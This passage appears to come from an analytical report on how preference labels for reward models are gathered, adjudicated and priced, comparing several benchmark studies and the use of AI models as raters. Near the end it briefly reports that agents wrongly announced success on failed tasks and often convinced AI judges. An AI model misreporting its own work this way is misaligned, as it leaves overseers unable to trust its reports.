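The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of three people, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers.

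Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt made the answers in position A look dominant. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. Forty-four prompts had a tie for first place. If ties had always gone to the earliest letter, A would have won about 56 prompts even with random acceptance, so tie-breaking alone could explain A's apparent dominance.

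Regardless of these figures, a forced choice between two good answers produces the same label as a choice between a good answer and a dangerous one. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would distinguish the two cases. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so we don't know how strongly one would penalise the acceptable answers that came second. The penalty would matter little if the answers differed only in style, but more if the same group's favourite kept coming second.

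### Would a panel replace the public's views?

The strongest objection to adjudicating values is that a panel would substitute its own views for the public's. Defenders can reply that a majority vote also overrides minority views, only less visibly. Both are partly right, and an example shows how much the result depends on who is on the panel.

Suppose 30% of the public prefers the first answer to the parent's request. If one randomly chosen person labels each similar pair, about 30% of the labels will favour that kind of answer. If five randomly chosen people vote on each pair, the share falls to 16%. If the developer instead draws the five from a profession in which only 10% of people share the minority's view, it falls below 1%. Voting alone therefore removes almost half of the minority's share of the labels, and voting by an unrepresentative panel removes nearly all of it.

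A standard reward model would score the majority's answer higher in all three cases. The individual labels help the minority only if the developer uses them, for instance to give different users different answers.

A vote among contractors may not represent the public either. Röttger and colleagues note that capturing the range of beliefs about an item takes dozens or hundreds of people from the relevant population. One project they cite had 641 people label the toxicity of only 15 texts. A developer who has five contractors judge each pair is in effect using a small panel, without choosing its members carefully or asking for their reasons.

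A panel's one real advantage is that it can write down why it chose an answer. Critics can then identify and challenge the moral assumption. This works only if the developer publishes the reasons and says who was on the panel.

### Who may adjudicate?

Medicine settles much of this question by licensing doctors who have trained and passed examinations. Patients let a pathologist decide whether a tumour is malignant because the pathologist knows something they don't. But the licence doesn't let the pathologist decide whether a competent patient will have surgery. The patient can accept the diagnosis and still refuse.

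Preference judgments need a similar division. People with relevant knowledge can adjudicate facts, the user has the best claim to say what an instruction meant, and whoever wrote a policy can decide what it covers. Taste doesn't need adjudication. When values are contested, no examination can certify that someone holds the right ones. A philosopher may be able to show that an argument is inconsistent, but that doesn't give them authority over a family's religion. Even three licensed psychiatrists disagreed about what a good answer to a distressed person should do.

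Developers have some claim to decide, because they are responsible for what they sell and a model needs default behaviour. The claim is stronger if they publish their rules. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that the Model Spec, the company's public document on model behaviour, gives people something concrete to question and improve. Developers have a weaker claim if users have few other models to choose from.

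Developers can also ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the survey that later supplied the data for CoVal. About 80% of the time, participants' rankings agreed with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. High average agreement is not very reassuring if people disagree with the policy mainly on the subjects where its legitimacy is most in doubt. OpenAI also warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

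OpenAI made the final decision on the changes that the survey suggested, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others after internal review. It had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings, because participants judged single answers and couldn't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

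*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that gives the public an earlier role. People contribute principles on an online deliberation platform, and the developer trains a model to follow them. Participants can then debate a general rule instead of reacting to one answer at a time. Someone still has to decide who takes part and how to turn their statements into principles.

Individual users can settle some questions for themselves, much as patients do when they consent to treatment. The parent can decide which beliefs to explain to the child. This works less well when other people bear the consequences. In another CoVal prompt, a manager thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The manager alone can't settle how the model should answer, because the women who apply for the job also have a stake in it.

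## Adjudication tried on preference data, and what it costs

Several teams that build tests for reward models have begun to settle disagreements much as medical panels do. In *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked images that AI models had edited on request. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), raters ranked long research reports written by AI systems. In *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), they compared answers to Chinese prompts. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the question was whether an AI agent had completed a computer task, such as editing a spreadsheet. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), hired experts judged answers to questions about images.

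| | Raters per item | When raters disagreed | What the team left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two, working together | They talked until they agreed | Pairs of images ranked as equal |
| Liu and colleagues | Three | They discussed the ranking | Unresolved sets, and sets where people completely disagreed with the AI scores |
| Wen and colleagues | Two | They discussed it, then passed it up through as many as three other teams | Ties and contradictory choices |
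| Sun and colleagues | Three | Two senior reviewers decided together | 109 of 1,128 runs, for quality problems |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Three | The majority decided | Three-way splits, and pairs the majority called equal |

### Did discussion make the labels more repeatable?

Only Luo and colleagues compared separate groups on the same items. Four experts, each working alone, labelled a sample of images. Eight experts labelled the same sample in four pairs, discussing each image as they went. The pairs were in effect four parallel panels. The table shows how often all four experts agreed and how often all four pairs agreed.

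| Question | Four experts alone | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the edit follow the instruction? | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Did the rest of the image stay the same? | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Which image is better overall? | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Agreement rose most on whether the rest of the image had stayed the same. One person can easily overlook a slightly distorted background, and a colleague can point it out, much as a radiologist can point out a missed fracture. Agreement on overall quality rose almost as much, although quality depends more on taste. Some of that rise may come from compromise. If the members of each pair settle on a judgment between their own, two pairs will differ less than two individuals.

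The experiment compared pairs who talked with single experts, so it can't show whether talking helped more than extra independent opinions would have. If the experts erred independently, an agreement rate of 79.1% would mean that each was wrong about 6% of the time. Four groups of three who voted without talking would then all have agreed about 96% of the time, more often than the pairs did. Real errors are probably not independent, so 96% is optimistic, but a vote of three would have been a fairer comparison.

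In the study by Liu and colleagues, three raters, each with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports independently and then discussed the rankings they disagreed on. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Agreement reached within one panel is weak evidence of quality. Having a second panel rank 50 of the 331 sets of reports would have been more informative.

The procedure of Wen and colleagues has the most steps. Two raters label independently and must agree at least 90% of the time. They discuss their differences by referring to the guidelines, not their own opinions. If they can't agree, the case goes to the team that delivers the data, then to an operations team, and finally to the developers of the algorithms. The delivery team also checks 30% of all labels, and the operations team independently checks another 30%. Managers hide items with known answers among these checks to see whether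 the reviewers are paying attention. These steps make individual mistakes less likely, but no second group repeated the whole procedure on the same items, so its repeatability is unknown.

Yasunaga and colleagues greatly improved agreement between raters without any discussion of individual items. In pilot rounds, some raters had marked answers down over doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. All three raters then agreed on 75% of yes-or-no judgments, up from 61%, which means that agreement between two raters rose from 74% to 83%. But the new instructions also changed the question. Raters who ignore small errors will agree more often, which is an improvement only if small errors don't matter to the developer.

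### Were the labels correct?

Whether an agent saved a spreadsheet is a matter of fact, so the labels of Sun and colleagues resemble diagnoses more than preferences. All three raters agreed on 75% of the runs. Senior reviewers settled the other 282, using the reasons the raters had written down. When the team later re-examined 373 runs for a set of especially hard cases, it found 18 wrong labels, or about 5%, which is evidence that adjudicated labels still contain errors. But the check used the same kind of review and concentrated on runs that had divided the raters, so it provides little information about runs on which all three made the same mistake. For many tasks, software could have inspected the saved file instead.

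Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated alpha" of 0.797, which isn't comparable with ordinary values of Krippendorff's alpha. If three raters are unanimous on 75% of yes-or-no labels, pairs of raters agree on 83.3% on average, and ordinary alpha can't be higher than about 0.67.

Yasunaga and colleagues had external verification for their mathematics and subject-knowledge questions, which came with answer keys. They had a model answer each question ten times, then chose one response with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. Three experts checked the reasoning behind the right answer, and the team discarded 40% of the remaining examples because of flaws the experts found. With an answer key alone, the team would have accepted these as good answers, and experts without a key might have missed some wrong final answers, so it made sense to use both.

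Wen and colleagues tested whether their labels had predictive value, as medical researchers do when they check whether a grade predicts later disease. They had each of 26 reward models choose the best of 32 answers to new prompts. Human raters had judged whether each answer beat a fixed alternative. Reward models that scored well on the human-labelled test tended to choose better answers, and the relationship was stronger than when GPT-4o had labelled the test. This supports using people as raters, but it doesn't show how much the discussions and checks contributed, because the team didn't repeat the comparison with unadjudicated human labels.

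### What happens when a team drops disputed items

Discarding disputed items makes a test set look cleaner, but it can also remove the items that distinguish good models from bad ones. Sun and colleagues' results allow an estimate of this loss. They kept 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the raters, as a separate part of their test set, and used the whole set to evaluate AI judges.

| AI judge | All 1,019 runs | 284 hard runs | The other 735 runs (calculated) |
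|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 97.1% |

Without the hard runs, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would appear to judge about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, released two years later. The exact figures depend on how the team chose the hard runs. About 70% of them are failures, and GPT-4o's score is especially low because it tends to accept failures as successes. A judge that rejected every run would score about 70%, as high as Claude Opus 4.8, so the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures is a better guide. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hard runs and GPT-4o scored 53.9%.

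The Chinese test omits a larger share of comparisons. Five answers to each of 2,492 prompts make 24,920 possible pairs, but the test contains only 17,600. In the other 29%, both answers ended up with the same rank, either because raters called them equal or because their choices formed a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which software turned into a tie. Not naming a winner for these pairs is reasonable, but a reward model's accuracy on the remaining 71% will overstate how well it predicts people's choices between two randomly chosen answers.

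Liu and colleagues took a bigger risk by starting with labels from two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and removing sets on which people completely disagreed with the judges' scores. These may have been the sets on which the judges were wrong. A test built this way favours models that make the same mistakes. The team points out that neither judge was among the 19 models it tested, but the overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over the next model was only about one percentage point, so the family link is a reason for caution but doesn't prove bias.

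A safer practice is to remove a disputed item from the main score only if it has no right answer, and to publish removed items separately with the raters' votes. Items with factual disputes should stay in the test once someone has settled the dispute.

### Effects on trained models

None of these teams isolated the effect of adjudication, which would require training one reward model on votes and another on labels that the same raters had discussed. Wen and colleagues compared human labels with GPT-4o's and tested whether a small set of human labels could improve a large set of AI labels. People supplied about 38,000 comparisons and GPT-4o about 332,000. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's labels, many of which contradicted each other. They then trained reward models from the same starting model on each version of the data.

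| Training labels | Accuracy on Chinese user prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench, an English test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Human and filtered GPT-4o together | 83.2% | 91.9% |

The human labels had an advantage on the Chinese test because people following the same procedure had also labelled the test. The evidence for the filter is stronger, because filtering raised accuracy by almost nine points on an English test made by other researchers. A developer who can afford to adjudicate only a few thousand prompts could use them in the same way, to clean a much larger set of cheap labels.

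Sun and colleagues filtered their training data by agreement between AI judges. They kept a run only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented, which left about 85% of the runs. But this filter removed many of the difficult runs that a reward model needs to learn from. In a second stage, they trained the model on about 3,100 runs that the model had sometimes misjudged, mostly failures that looked like successes.

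After both stages, the larger of their two models caught 60% of the failures in the hard set, up from 37% for the model they started with, but it recognised only 69% of the successes, down from 84%. Its average accuracy on the two groups rose only from 60.3% to 64.3%. Most of the change therefore resembles a radiologist adopting a stricter threshold, with a smaller gain in skill. The results don't show how much the agreement filter contributed, because the team changed several things at once.

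Luo and colleagues also trained an image editor twice, once with an off-the-shelf reward model that scored about 62% on their human-labelled test and once with their own, which scored about 73%. The editor trained with their model received a higher overall rating on a separate benchmark, 6.68 compared with 6.42. They used the adjudicated labels only for testing, but the reward model that did better on the test also produced the better editor. With only two reward models, this could be a coincidence.

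Simply keeping split labels seems less promising, since the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the spread of votes predicted individual choices hardly better than a standard model did.

### The price of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants to label 10,000 preference pairs and two raters agree on 73% of them, leaving 2,700 disputes. Estimating the price requires several assumptions:

- **Time per label:** the raters of Wen and colleagues complete about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If the time depends on how many answers they read, comparing two answers takes eight minutes.
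- **Expert pay:** Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour, which makes an eight-minute label cost about $33.
- **Cheap labels:** Ghafouri and colleagues' example of a $5,000 budget for 10,000 labels implies 50 cents each. That would be only $3.75 an hour for eight-minute labels, so it is realistic only for much quicker judgments.
- **Discussion:** the dementia experts in Handels and colleagues' study took about one and a half times as long to discuss a patient as to assess one alone. At that rate, a discussion between two raters costs as much as three labels.
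- **Other costs:** the estimate leaves out recruitment, training, software and management, and assumes that every discussion ends in agreement.

| Method | Labels, or equivalent work | Hours at eight minutes | Cost at $250 an hour | Cost at 50 cents a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 10,000 | 1,333 | $333,000 | $5,000 |
| Two labels, with a third to break ties | 22,700 | 3,027 | $757,000 | $11,350 |
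| Two labels, then discussion of disputes | 28,100 | 3,747 | $937,000 | $14,050 |
| Three votes per pair | 30,000 | 4,000 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 |

The hours and the expert prices would halve if a comparison took four minutes, but the ratios between the methods would stay the same.

If each rater independently mislabels 16% of pairs, as in the earlier examples, single labels leave about 1,600 pairs wrong, and either a tie-break or a three-way vote leaves about 690 wrong. The three-way vote needs about 7,300 more labels than the tie-break, and they add only a record of how divided the raters were on every pair.

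The tie-break requires 12,700 extra labels to correct about 910, or roughly 14 per correction. Each correction therefore costs $7 at the cheap rate and over $460 at the expert rate. For training data, the developer would usually do better to use those extra labels on new pairs.

Discussion is worth its price only if it settles disputes more accurately than a third rater, who would settle 84% of them correctly. If two raters who talked settled 95% correctly, about 390 pairs would still be wrong, mostly ones where both had made the same mistake from the start. If they settled only 84% correctly, the developer would have paid for 5,400 extra labels' worth of work without getting more accuracy than a third rater provides.

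These reductions in errors disappear if the raters disagree because of taste, so the developer should sort the disputes before paying anyone to discuss them. If errors play a part in 14% to 24% of disputes, as in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, only about 380 to 650 of the 2,700 would need a discussion of facts. Discussing only these would take the equivalent of 1,100 to 1,900 labels, compared with 8,100 for discussing all 2,700. To find them, the developer would need raters to write a short reason for every label, which takes some extra time.

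Better instructions could save money too. If they improved agreement by as much as they did for Yasunaga and colleagues, about 900 of the disputes would never arise. Skipping those discussions would save about $90,000 at the expert rate, far more than a pilot with a hundred pairs should cost.

### The price of a 500-pair test set

Full adjudication is much easier to afford for a small test set. Suppose three experts label all 500 pairs independently, which takes 1,500 labels. If each expert makes a mistake on 16% of pairs, they will all agree on about 60% and need to discuss the other 200. A three-person discussion takes as much expert time as 4.5 labels, so the total work is equivalent to about 2,400 labels. That is 320 hours, or $80,000 at the expert rate, less than a fifth of the $423,000 that tie-breaks would add to the cost of the 10,000 training pairs.

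Having a second panel adjudicate 200 of the pairs to check whether the labels are repeatable would add about $32,000. If each label cost 50 cents, the main panel would cost about $1,200 and the second about $480.

The estimate works out to 38 minutes per pair, close to the 43 minutes per run that Sun and colleagues spent. Their total was roughly 800 hours for 1,128 runs, including the time for senior reviews and the second look at hard cases. Their raters had to read long records of an agent's actions, so short chatbot answers might take much less time.

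A set of 500 pairs is still small. If a reward model gets 84% of them right, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 87%, so the test can't reliably detect a difference of one or two points between models. To rank models that close, the money would be better spent on more pairs with one label each.

### AI models as extra raters

An AI model is a much cheaper rater than any of these people. Sun and colleagues paid about $100, or ten cents a run, for Claude Opus 4.8 to judge their full test, and $45 for GPT-5.5 to do the same. Could such a model provide the third label?

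*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test checks whether the model's labels are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen person, which can be judged by how close they are to the majority's choice. Because a model is cheaper, it doesn't have to beat people by much. This test is more informative than a kappa between the model and the majority because it compares the model with the people it would replace.

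On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one of the four prompting methods. That is a fairly low bar, because there were many chances to pass. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also far behind those available in late 2026, so the pass rate is out of date.

The test's main limitation, however capable the model, is that it measures agreement with other raters, not accuracy, when nobody has verified the answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a model always prefers the confident answer. The model matches the majority every time, while a randomly chosen person does so only 60% of the time, so the model would pass easily despite being wrong about every pair.

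Using this model as an arbiter would make the labels worse. One person labelling alone would choose the wrong answer 60% of the time. If two people label each pair and the model breaks ties, the final label is right only when both people choose the right answer, which happens 16% of the time. The error rate rises to 84%, compared with 65% for a vote of three people.

There is evidence that people and models do share some biases. Wen and colleagues found that both their raters and GPT-4o tended, though not strongly, to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate. GPT-4o also favoured the later answer, while people showed no clear position preference. Randomising the order deals with the position bias, but adding GPT-4o to a human panel would not correct the length bias.

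Confident claims can also mislead both human raters and AI judges. In Sun and colleagues' study, AI judges accepted failures as successes about three times as often as they made the opposite mistake. They relied heavily on the agent's own account, so an agent that wrongly announced success often convinced them. Human raters had disagreed about many of the same runs. In one case from Liu and colleagues, a judge praised a report for giving precise figures and naming a journal, while acknowledging that the citations might not be real.

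Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. If three judges had each been wrong on 11% of runs, independently of the others, their vote would have been right about 97% of the time. The researchers also note that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but taking advantage of this would require knowing which judge to believe on each run. A judge that always said "success" and another that always said "failure" would together reach 100% on the same measure.

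Anyone using a panel of models must also decide what to do with disputed items. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had AI judges vote on how agents responded to risky situations, and left cases with no majority out of their main results. They sensibly checked the main labels against human annotations, but the omitted cases may be the ones that most need human judgment.

A developer who wants to use a model as a rater should therefore compare it with human raters on items with verified answers, including some where the wrong answer is longer or sounds more confident. If the model does better than the people, it can reasonably label similar items. In factual disputes, asking the model for evidence that raters can check may be more useful than giving it a vote.
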